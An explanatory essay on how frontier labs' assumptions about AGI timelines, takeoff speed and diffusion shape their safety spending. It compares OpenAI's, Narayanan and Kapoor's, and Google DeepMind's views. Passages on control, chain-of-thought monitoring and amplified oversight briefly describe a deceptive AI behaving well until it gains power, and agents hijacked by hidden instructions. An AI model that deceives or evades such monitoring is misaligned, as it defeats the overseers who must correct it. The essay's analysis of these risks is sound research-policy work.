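# How an AI lab's assumptions about the arrival of AGI shape its spending on safety

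## Takeoff, diffusion and the kinds of safety work a lab can fund

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also fund safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because a user wants the harm or because a system has aims its developers never intended. Much of this research is meant to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it.

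A lab has to fund safety work before anyone knows how AGI will arrive, so each line of work is a bet. For example, studying how released models fail is much more useful if the next model resembles the last one than if it doesn't. A safety budget makes sense only under some set of assumptions about how AGI will arrive, even if nobody at the lab has written them down.

### Timelines, continuity, speed and diffusion

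Arguments about the arrival of AGI tend to conflate four questions: when it will arrive (timelines), whether capability will grow without large leaps (continuity), how much calendar time that growth will take (speed), and how existing AI capabilities will spread through firms, governments and daily life (diffusion). An answer to one of these questions settles little about the others.

The predicted date of AGI depends on which event one is predicting. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, report a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave even odds of machines that outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of labour at 2116. Both dates look late compared with newer forecasts, and the wording of the questions probably explains some of the 69-year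 gap. But the second question also covers deployment as well as capability. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it reaches widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity or labour markets. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

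People disagree about how long the gaps between these stages will last. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganising a firm around one. The gaps matter for safety because capability could advance quickly inside a lab while the economy barely changes, which would give outsiders little warning. Capability could also improve only modestly, with everybody adopting the improvements at once.

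In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define approximate continuity to mean that general capabilities make no large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually. They deliberately set no limit on progress per month. If AI systems take over much of the research, the inputs themselves may grow very quickly, and a lab could move in weeks through a series of steps that once took years, without making a large jump at any point.

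Forecasters also use "continuous" for progress that follows the trend extrapolated from past data. Progress can meet one definition without meeting the other, since a boom in automated research might bend the historical curve sharply upward and yet stay smooth relative to its inputs. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025), a single-author piece from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a longstanding critic of the labs, uses the word in the trend-based sense. It objects that readers take "continuous" to mean "slow", or even "safe", when a change that everyone can predict may still be more than anyone can handle.

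A continuous takeoff can still be fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay about the forecaster Tom Davidson's model, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. Davidson expected about three years to pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

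Takeoff speed can also vary while the date of AGI's arrival stays fixed. Ajeya Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, supposes that by mid-2028 AI can automate all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks what happens next. On the classic fast view, AI that improves AI yields vastly superhuman systems within months. Physical technology barely advances during that time, then advances by centuries within months or less. On the "slow" view, the feedback loop also requires automating physical production, so takeoff takes years and people outside the labs see signs of it beforehand. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, only research that speeds up modestly or continues at its old pace. Cotra grants that people who expect a slower takeoff usually also expect it to start later.

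### Why a "slow" takeoff is still very fast

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the best-known test for whether a takeoff is slow or fast. It is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If output grew by 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% in successive years, the takeoff would be slow, because output would have more than doubled in four years without doubling in any one of them. If output grew by 3% a year until the year in which it doubled, the takeoff would be fast.

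The world economy would have to grow about 19% a year to double in four years. At 3%, roughly its recent pace, doubling takes about 23 years. A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be an upheaval without precedent in the growth of the world economy, and "slow" means only that some of the upheaval comes before the steepest part. Kokotajlo, writing for the research project AI Impacts, applies the same four-to-one comparison to the past over longer periods, comparing the 300 years after 1300 with the 1,200 years before them.

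Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, objects to the label "slow" because such a takeoff may well reach AGI sooner, and prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp". In a smooth takeoff, moderately capable AI is already used to develop the next generation of AI, so each gain helps produce the next, whereas in a sharp one AI contributes little to its own development until near the end. AGI can therefore arrive both soon and gradually. Sarma and colleagues similarly think that *AI 2027*, a scenario with a very early date for AGI, may be consistent with a gradual takeoff.

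Christiano's test measures output, which reflects both the growth of capability and its diffusion. A leap in capability inside a lab would therefore show up late, which is a weakness for anyone planning safety work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition avoids this problem by using the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Bostrom calls minutes to days fast, months to years moderate, and decades to centuries slow. A two-year takeoff could therefore be moderate for Bostrom and slow for Christiano, even if they agreed on what would happen.

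### Three scenarios

In the gradual scenario, capabilities improve step by step and society has years to adapt to each step. Some people expect this because they think hardware, data or diminishing returns will stall technical progress. In the version Sarma and colleagues describe, a decade or more might separate AI that fully automates research and development from superintelligence. Others may accept that technical progress will be rapid but still expect regulation, liability and the slow reorganisation of firms to set the pace of adoption.

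The fast-continuous scenario also has no large leap between one model and the next, but the steps come so quickly that they leave little calendar time. Writers often call people who expect this "gradualists", which can be confusing. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, which introduces a 2021 debate between Christiano and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, summarizes the gradualist story as a steady ramp without huge jumps, by the end of which the world economy has been growing wildly for several years. That is a fast-continuous scenario by the definitions above.

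In the sudden-jump scenario, AI goes from manageable to overwhelmingly capable, and no intermediate stage lasts long enough, or resembles the end state closely enough, to teach anyone much. *Foom & Doom 1* describes the classic version, in which a small team with very little compute builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. Cotra's "slow" view contains the same kind of feedback loop, but the sudden jump differs in having no useful intermediate stage.

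Few organisations hold any of these views in a pure form. Sarma and colleagues treat the positions in their review as ideal types and note that one person may expect AGI soon but be unsure about diffusion. A lab can also think one scenario is the most likely and still fund some safety work in case another occurs.

### The safety bets

Control means keeping an AI system from causing serious harm even if its aims are bad. Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider, with limits on what it can access and close monitoring of what it does. One form of control is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of unwanted aims or actions.

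Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Shah and colleagues plan to use it mainly to strengthen other defences. For example, a monitor can use a model's internal activity as well as its text output.

A lab can bet on using AI systems to do the research that makes later AI systems safe. This is attractive because the labour can grow with the problem, so safety work might keep up when AI also speeds up the development of new models. The bet requires AI that is capable enough to do the research and trustworthy enough for people to rely on the results.

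Societal resilience is the ability of society outside the labs to withstand, absorb and recover from harm involving AI. Examples in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) include screening DNA synthesis orders to guard against AI-assisted biological attacks, and protocols for responding to cyberattacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) made resilience a separate pillar of its research agenda because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone is not enough.

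Pacing means deliberately slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a lab that, at full speed, spends half of its compute on capability research and 5% on safety, and passes through takeoff in 18 months. Such a lab paces itself by cutting the share of compute it gives to capability research or by pausing outright, and safety research can continue during the pause.

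### How a scenario changes what a bet is worth

The value of safety work can depend on when and how AGI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives examples where only the date matters: a detailed plan for reducing risk with techniques that are ready today is most valuable if AGI comes soon, while a strong AI safety community in China, which would take a long time to build, is more valuable if AGI comes late. Some work is useful either way, because researchers who gather around an urgent problem can move to another if there turns out to be more time. When continuity, speed and diffusion are also considered, a scenario affects the value of safety work in four main ways.

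The shape of takeoff affects how many warnings and second tries a lab gets. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. OpenAI then thought of AGI as a single discontinuous moment, and on that view the only way to practise was to treat weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. It has since adopted iterative deployment, in which it releases successive models and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. Safety work that improves through trial and error benefits from a series of small failures, but in a sudden jump a safeguard has to work the first time. A fast but continuous takeoff may give a lab plenty of warnings and hardly any time to act on them.

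Even with many failures to study, a lab can learn the wrong things if lessons from weaker models don't carry over to stronger ones. The MIRI response gives an example. OpenAI researchers reported in 2022 that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws in AI-written summaries. A year later, OpenAI announced that its existing techniques relied on human supervision and would not scale to superintelligence. The early experiments were the start of a lasting method if such critiques become more helpful as models improve, but they made only one generation of models safer if the critiques stop helping once no human can judge them.

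A short takeoff also limits the time and labour left for safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to model an 18-month takeoff in which capability research speeds up 28-fold. The lab can respond by moving compute into safety, but in this model half of all safety learning doesn't depend on the compute set aside for it, and the other half grows only with the square root of that compute. A lab that raised its safety share from 5% to 100%, a twentyfold increase, would learn 0.5 + 0.5√20 ≈ 2.7 times as fast. These figures are assumptions, not measurements, and a different exponent would change them considerably. But if returns diminish at roughly this rate, a late increase in spending cannot make up for lost months, and research that needs a decade of human work is a poor investment for a lab that expects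 a short takeoff.

Finally, a lab's money adds less where others will do the work anyway. Bengio and colleagues list concerns about reliability and security among the main obstacles to adopting AI agents, systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Companies that sell agents therefore have a commercial reason to stop attackers from hijacking the agents with hidden instructions, and if takeoff is gradual, those companies and their customers have years to do it. But hardly anyone outside a lab will pay to check the AI systems it uses internally to supervise other AI. If takeoff is fast and happens mostly inside the labs, few people elsewhere will be able to see that this work is needed.

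## The gradual view: learn from each release and let society adapt

If AI improves step by step, a lab can use each release to prepare for the next, and so can the schools, firms and regulators affected by it. OpenAI defends this view mostly by pointing to what a lab learns from releasing models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a new technology takes decades to change society, however quickly it improves in the laboratory. Both arguments favour learning from real use over preparing for a single decisive moment, but they rest on different premises, so one could be wrong even if the other is right.

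### OpenAI's argument for releasing models

In its March 2025 statement, OpenAI compares two scenarios for the arrival of AGI. In the discontinuous scenario, AGI arrives in a single leap, and a lab can only practice for it. OpenAI uses this scenario to explain its early caution over GPT-2.

If AI progress is continuous, the first AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Each system resembles the one before, so a lab can learn from one system's failures how the next is likely to fail. Some failures appear only once many people use a system for purposes its developers didn't foresee, and those failures do less damage while the system is weak. If a lab holds a model back, it may not discover these problems until they appear in a more capable system. OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

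Examples of failures that laboratory tests missed are easy to find. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Sydney, an early version of the Bing chatbot, which began behaving erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected anyone to continue past a handful of turns. They also describe a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health-software company Epic, that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is very informative in old patient records but doesn't help detect sepsis before anyone has noticed that the patient is ill. Real use exposed both mistakes, but hospitals and their patients bore the consequences of the second.

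OpenAI says that people who thought AI progress was discontinuous saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while those who thought it was continuous saw a chance to learn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, arguing that ChatGPT's main effects were to set off a surge of spending on language models and to help turn OpenAI into a product company. Those effects would have followed whether or not progress was continuous, and a lab that counts only the lessons from a release leaves them out.

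OpenAI had made much of the same case two years earlier in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). It said it wanted to learn from less powerful systems to avoid having "one shot to get it right". It also said that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it hard to settle the rules in advance. It argued that gradual release would let people try the technology and let economies and laws adjust while the stakes were fairly low.

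OpenAI also said in the 2023 statement that it would change its plans significantly if the harms of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits, and that the leading developers might have to slow down together at critical points. Although it favored a step-by-step method, it expected that even a transition that started slowly would move quickly in its final stages.

### Why short timelines might be safer

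*Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a forum discussion of the 2023 statement, quotes a passage from it in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, divides the possible futures into four, according to whether timelines to AGI are short or long and whether takeoff is slow or fast. Altman says many people at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff would be safest.

People worried about AGI might still want a slow takeoff to begin soon, partly to avoid a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly put to use once they had the right method. If the world spends ten years building chips while AI research stands still, the first lab to resume might advance very fast. Labs that continue research at full speed use the chips as they become available, which leaves less unused computing power to accelerate the later stages.

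*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 reconstruction by two writers with no ties to OpenAI, lays out the full argument in four steps:

1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one. Society has time to respond, capabilities don't leap past the existing safeguards, and each generation of models can help with the alignment of the next, meaning the work of making its behaviour match what people intend.
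2. Such a takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. The overhang is smaller, and in 2023 there were only a few frontier labs, all of them Western and most of them openly concerned about safety, so they might agree to slow down when it mattered.
3. A month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on very capable systems and governments tend to regulate in response to things they can see.
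4. The route is survivable. Labs can slow down when a test reveals a dangerous capability, and AI assistants that are not themselves dangerous can help with alignment research.

The argument is about the likelihood of a slow takeoff. If one were guaranteed either way, longer timelines would be better because they would add preparation time, so the argument depends heavily on its third step. Two commenters on the post estimate the effect of a pause, using figures that nobody has measured. One suggests that about half of AI progress comes from better chips, which keep improving while developers pause. A six-month pause would then gain six months at today's level of capability and lose about three months at a later, more dangerous level. That would be worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than two months now. The other commenter guesses that a month during takeoff is worth ten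 months now for alignment research, in which case the pause would gain six months and lose the equivalent of thirty.

Other commenters object that a lab can't choose a slow takeoff. It can bring AGI forward by spending more, but the speed of takeoff depends largely on how the technology works. If takeoff is fast anyway, the lab has given up preparation time for nothing. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* points out that Altman's efforts to expand the supply of AI chips also conflict with his warnings about a compute overhang. Labs could avoid an overhang by using the new chips at once, but that would speed up the takeoff that Altman wanted to be slow.

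The second step has held up worst because it relied on a small group of Western labs that could coordinate before others caught up. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that adversaries, especially nation states, can match frontier capabilities within months. A lab that races ahead in order to slow down later now has little time to do so before others catch up.

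### What OpenAI's view favours spending on

A lab that learns from each model needs good measurements of what the model does. OpenAI says it runs evaluations throughout training and deployment, and often designs them by first asking how someone could cause harm. Some dangers, such as a model that deceives its operator, may not yet have appeared in ordinary use. OpenAI looks for ways to produce such behaviour in a secure environment where the model has restricted capabilities. After release, it monitors the model continuously and draws on public information.

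Since testing will miss some problems, the lab also pays for several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trains models to follow safety values, handle conflicting instructions and resist inputs designed to trick them, then adds monitoring and information security around the model. The lab hopes that an attack would have to get past every layer. If three layers each missed one attack in ten, independently of one another, only one attack in a thousand would succeed. But if the attacks that get past one layer tend to get past the others, close to one in ten could succeed. It is therefore worth paying to test the layers together, as OpenAI says it does, and not only one at a time.

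OpenAI also wants safety methods that improve as models do. It has used GPT-4 to help develop content policies and make moderation decisions, and it reports using the reasoning abilities of a later model, o1, to improve that model's alignment. If AI develops gradually, such methods can improve as the safety problem grows.

This approach gives less weight to theory developed before the systems exist. OpenAI says it does not assume that theoretical principles alone can predict every future problem. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative found it strange to play down one tool when a lab could use them all, as he told *Fortune* in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). His criticism is fair if theory and testing compete for a small budget. OpenAI's own warning that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive"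 for later ones also supports it, because a lab needs some theory to judge which lessons will still apply.

### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and took part in the discussions about GPT-2, disputes the company's account of that release. Nolan reports that OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but at first gave only a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration. It later released a partial version, then the full model months after that. Brundage says that OpenAI shared what it had learned at each step, and that this was already iterative deployment. By his account, none of the caution came from thinking that AGI would arrive in a single jump.

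The order of events supports Brundage's account of what OpenAI did, though it can't show what everyone at the company was thinking. OpenAI's general argument doesn't depend on the GPT-2 example, but the example matters because OpenAI uses it to present caution and learning as opposites, and the release seems to have involved both. Mowshowitz adds that many critics at the time wanted OpenAI to publish the whole model immediately, after which nobody could have withdrawn it. The staged release tested whether the model was harmful while OpenAI could still turn it off. The model turned out not to be harmful, so the caution looks foolish only in hindsight.

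Brundage's larger worry is that the burden of proof will shift. A lab that remembers GPT-2 as a false alarm may start to release models by default and demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it holds one back. It could then spend most of its safety budget on monitoring and repairs. If it had to show that a model was safe first, it would need to pay for thorough tests before release and be prepared for the results to delay it.

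Trager argues that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes only a little, but that some of OpenAI's systems may differ greatly from their predecessors. Mowshowitz lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and the research agent Deep Research as releases that plausibly opened up new kinds of use, and expects more such shifts, including some at which existing safeguards stop working. Capabilities may still have grown smoothly across these releases. A small improvement in reliability can lead people to trust a model to work alone, and the risks then change much more than the test scores.

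In its published response, MIRI also sees a contradiction in OpenAI's timetable. OpenAI says that the world after AGI will probably differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s, and that this transformation will start within a few years. OpenAI's argument depends on successive systems resembling each other and on having enough time between them to find and fix problems, which such rapid change might not allow. In its statement, OpenAI defends the first assumption but says little about the second.

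The response also objects that OpenAI doesn't know how to align superintelligence and hopes that future AI will help find a way. For this to work, AI must become good enough at alignment research to help before it becomes able to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows where either threshold lies, or whether the gap between them is large enough to be useful. OpenAI concedes that the approach is unproven and says it will gather evidence as it builds more capable systems. The response argues that this gets the burden of proof backwards, because scientific curiosity doesn't oblige anyone to run an experiment that might kill everyone.

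This objection is much stronger against some future system than against the models of 2025. Mowshowitz, who shares many of MIRI's fears, thought that releasing models with proper precautions was beneficial on balance at the time, but only for a lab that also uses its releases to learn when it should stop. OpenAI may limit a release by offering a risky model only to trusted users, or by keeping the model in the lab and releasing only the tools the model develops. It also has a policy, the Preparedness Framework, for testing models against release criteria. But the argument from continuity doesn't tell a lab when to stop, because nothing in a smooth series of models indicates that the next one is the first that the lab must get right.

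### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor rely much less on smooth progress. They accept that AI methods could improve suddenly but deny that this would transform society suddenly. The technologies they call "normal" include electricity and the internet as well as AI, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They claim that AI will affect the world through the same slow process as those earlier technologies.

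They divide that process into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products that people can use. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows, often with changes to organisations and laws. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives the example of an AI code editor built on a language model, which individuals then use to make simple apps. In time, this might lead to software tailored to each person.

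Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can move. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more realistic tests and the tests produced better data. But this took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely put large numbers of unreliable cars on public roads. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten, so an AI product may have to be refined by trial and error in each industry, or even in each firm.

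Adoption is particularly slow where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most still ran on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Even where many people use AI, they may use it little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Similarly, electricity brought factories large gains only after their owners had rearranged buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

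Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that putting a capability into a product doesn't mean it is widely used. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered ChatGPT users models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. That 2025 figure fell out of date almost immediately, because OpenAI began switching users to those models automatically. This is evidence that adoption can lag long after release and that a small product change can end the lag.

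The journalist Derek Thompson later found the economic argument persuasive. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, he noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that American economic growth had been average and unemployment was below 5%. We would expect such figures if AI diffuses slowly, but also if a takeoff is happening mostly inside the labs and hasn't yet reached the wider economy, so they do little to distinguish the gradual scenario from the fast-continuous one.

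### Resilience over restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the same chain of stages that people have many chances to intervene after a lab has built an AI system, because AI does harm when people deploy it. They argue that a system can't cause a catastrophe through capability alone, because it also needs power, such as access to money, machines or important decisions. They would rather limit that power than focus on the system's aims. Many safety researchers doubt that anyone can keep power from a sufficiently capable system, and so try to make sure that its aims are good.

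Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary caution to do much to keep unsafe systems out of powerful roles. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down long before anybody put it in charge of a factory. A deceptive system, however, might behave well until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem that developers can tackle by running tests, building better AI tools to detect it and examining a model's internals. Their view of safety probably depends most on this point, because if tests don't reliably catch deception, a good record in minor jobs is little evidence of what a system will do in major ones.

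Proponents of the gradual view want most of the defences against deliberate misuse to sit outside the model. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or a scam. Training the model to refuse would block many honest users, while a criminal could split the job into harmless-looking pieces. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work no matter who wrote the message. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to control dangerous materials and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

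This leads them to prefer resilience to nonproliferation, their term for limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They think such limits would fail, because the necessary knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. AI has no bottleneck comparable to the scarcity of enriched uranium, which nuclear controls could rely on. Restriction also makes everybody dependent on a few models, and a society that relies on it has little other protection if someone steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one.

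Most of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor propose would help in any scenario. These include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and better defences for critical software. The others would help only if AI is a normal technology, as they argue. Open models and more competition would spread power widely in that case, but would make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this, and recommend that governments pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

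But slow diffusion doesn't protect anyone from attackers. A hospital may need years to reorganise its work around AI, while a criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say their argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They note that automated tools for finding software flaws have far outperformed unaided humans for years and are free to download, yet mostly help defenders, who know their own systems better and can fix what they find. Kapoor and Narayanan don't promise the same outcome for AI. They warn that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and accept that limiting access to new models might help in the short run. If a restriction gives defenders only a few months, they need to use that time to prepare.

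A lab that takes the normal-technology view would shift money towards making systems easy for other people to control. This might mean agents with access only to what a task requires, actions that a user can undo, and logs that an auditor can read. The lab would also favour early access for defenders and public reports of how people misuse models. Training models to refuse harmful requests would remain useful, especially against casual offenders, but would no longer be the main defence. Much of the work would fall to governments and the organisations that deploy AI, and a lab can support that work but can't do it for them. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government has so far done little of its share.

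### Years or decades

In 2025, before its outlook changed again, OpenAI expected AGI to begin transforming the world within a few years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected the transformation to take decades. They differed partly because of their views on recursive self-improvement. OpenAI had warned in 2023 that AI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their 2025 guide that even a system that redesigns itself can't remove external limits, such as regulations, the habits of firms and the time an experiment takes. In a footnote, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

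They have since given that possibility more attention. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct unless some discontinuity occurs, and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. Narayanan still denied that any milestone inside a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They said that adapting to advanced AI would require evidence about both the prospects of self-improvement and the pace of diffusion. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and call resilience the most neglected defence.

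Each side may be right about the part it has studied most closely, with capabilities advancing as fast as OpenAI expects and institutions adapting as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In that case the lab would still learn from each release, but regulators and firms would be several models behind, and the adaptation that both arguments depend on would come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that slow institutions are also slow to hand power to AI. That is reassuring about banks and hospitals, but less so about attackers or the labs themselves, which can use a new model in their own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it.

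## The fast but continuous view: Google DeepMind and Anthropic

A lab that uses each new model to help build the next could speed up its own research long before the rest of the economy changes. Google DeepMind (Google's main AI lab) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) both plan for the possibility of this kind of fast but continuous takeoff.

Suppose each new generation of models takes 100 person-years of research. A team of 100 people would need a year to do it. If AI systems added the work of another 4,900 people, the lab would need about a week, provided it also had enough computing power for the experiments. The new model would improve on the old one by the same amount, but the lab would have had a week to study the old one instead of a year.

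### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

Shah and colleagues set out Google DeepMind's version of this view in an April 2025 paper. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still called that paper the best place to read their team's overall vision, although by then the team was concentrating on getting its methods into production.

The 2025 paper deals with harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, so a lab can't wait until something goes wrong and then fix it. But a lab that acts before it understands a risk may waste its effort or make things worse. Shah and colleagues therefore prepare for the capabilities they can foresee and leave the rest for later. They have in mind AI that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They use five assumptions to judge which capabilities are foreseeable.

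Shah and colleagues assume, first, that the current paradigm will continue, meaning that developers will keep applying more computing power and data to systems that learn and search, and will keep finding more efficient methods. Their paper cites estimates that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, while the amount needed for a given level of performance has halved every eight months. Multiplied together, these trends amount to roughly an elevenfold increase in effective computing power each year. Shah and colleagues think both trends could plausibly continue until 2030, so they work on safety methods for systems trained in roughly today's way. Such systems need accurate feedback on whether their actions are good or bad. Much of the agenda is therefore about producing that feedback, training on the cases where a model is most likely to fail,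 and using monitors that need little computing power to pass only suspicious cases to monitors that need more.

The paper also assumes that there is no human ceiling, meaning that AI won't stop improving when it matches the best people. In chess, AI kept improving past that point, and the best program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, against a human record of 2882. A gap that large implies that the program would score about 99% against the strongest player in history. People can't reliably judge such a program's moves, and they may be no better at judging superhuman code or research. Google DeepMind therefore wants AI to help with the supervision, an approach it calls amplified oversight. For example, two copies of a model might each show a human judge the flaws in the other's answers. The paper expects AI to eventually do the vast majority of the intellectual work in AI safety.

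Shah and colleagues assume only that the timeline is uncertain. They find powerful AI by 2030 plausible, but the forecasts they review vary widely and keep changing. Ajeya Cotra, for example, moved her median date for AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution from 2052 to 2040 in two years. Google DeepMind therefore wants "anytime" methods, which a lab could add to its existing training process at short notice. This excludes slower work, such as the theory of goal-directed systems and mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended. Shah and colleagues think such work deserves funding, but don't want a frontier lab's main plan to depend on it.

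Their fourth assumption is that AI could plausibly accelerate its own development. They illustrate this with a model from economics, in which *A* is the efficiency of AI software and *I* is the amount of research:

growth rate of *A* = θ × *I*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much additional research helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *I* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the one before if λ is larger than β, and more time if β is larger.

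The data don't settle whether λ or β is larger. One estimate from computer chess puts λ/β at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which points towards a slowdown. In four other areas of software the median estimates are above 1, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes it too favourable to acceleration, but it also leaves out any growth in the number of chips, which has the opposite effect. Shah and colleagues conclude that a lab should be ready for acceleration, and that AI would then have to speed up safety research too. They contrast their approach with OpenAI's 2022 plan, which made automated alignment research the main goal. Google DeepMind regards automation as a way to do its existing research faster.

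The last assumption, approximate continuity relative to inputs, supports testing safety methods on each model and correcting them as flaws appear. It also supports designing those methods for the systems a lab might build over the next several increases in scale, rather than for arbitrarily capable ones. Some surprises are tolerable, provided they are rare, are limited to narrow skills, and don't take a model from incompetent to reliable in one step.

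The evidence for continuous progress is better for general ability than for particular skills. Researchers who extrapolated average scores on broad tests across a tenfold increase in computing power were off by at most 20 percentage points, a wide margin but much smaller than the gap between useless and expert. On individual tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% in one step. In both examples they give, developers had increased training compute about tenfold or more. A lab can therefore affect how continuous its progress looks by choosing how much to increase compute between training runs.

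Google DeepMind already relies on continuity when it tests models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah said that the company's tests for dangerous capabilities give warning well before a model becomes dangerous. If last month's model was safely below the threshold, the company can release this month's without repeating the test. Shah, who was speaking personally, didn't extend this reasoning to a model's inclinations. Small changes late in training can make a model behave much worse than its predecessor, so the lab has to test the new model's behaviour if the case for releasing it depends on good behaviour.

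### What would break the plan

The paper is fairly open about how it could be wrong. If the current paradigm stalls, much of the research loses its relevance, but so do the dangers it addresses. A new paradigm would be worse, because progress might continue while many of the plans stopped making sense. The paper says it would then be necessary to "fundamentally reconsider" the approach.

Their defences against misuse also depend on dangerous capabilities coming from large models that a few companies control. If such a capability came instead from several easily copied components working together, safeguarding one of them would achieve little, because an attacker could rebuild it without the safeguard. Outsiders might also discover a technique that makes released models much more capable, giving users abilities that nobody had tested.

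A single leap from today's chatbots to AI that made all human work obsolete would very likely expose some major problem that the authors had missed. They would also count it as a leap if capability grew far faster than the computing power, data and research effort behind it.

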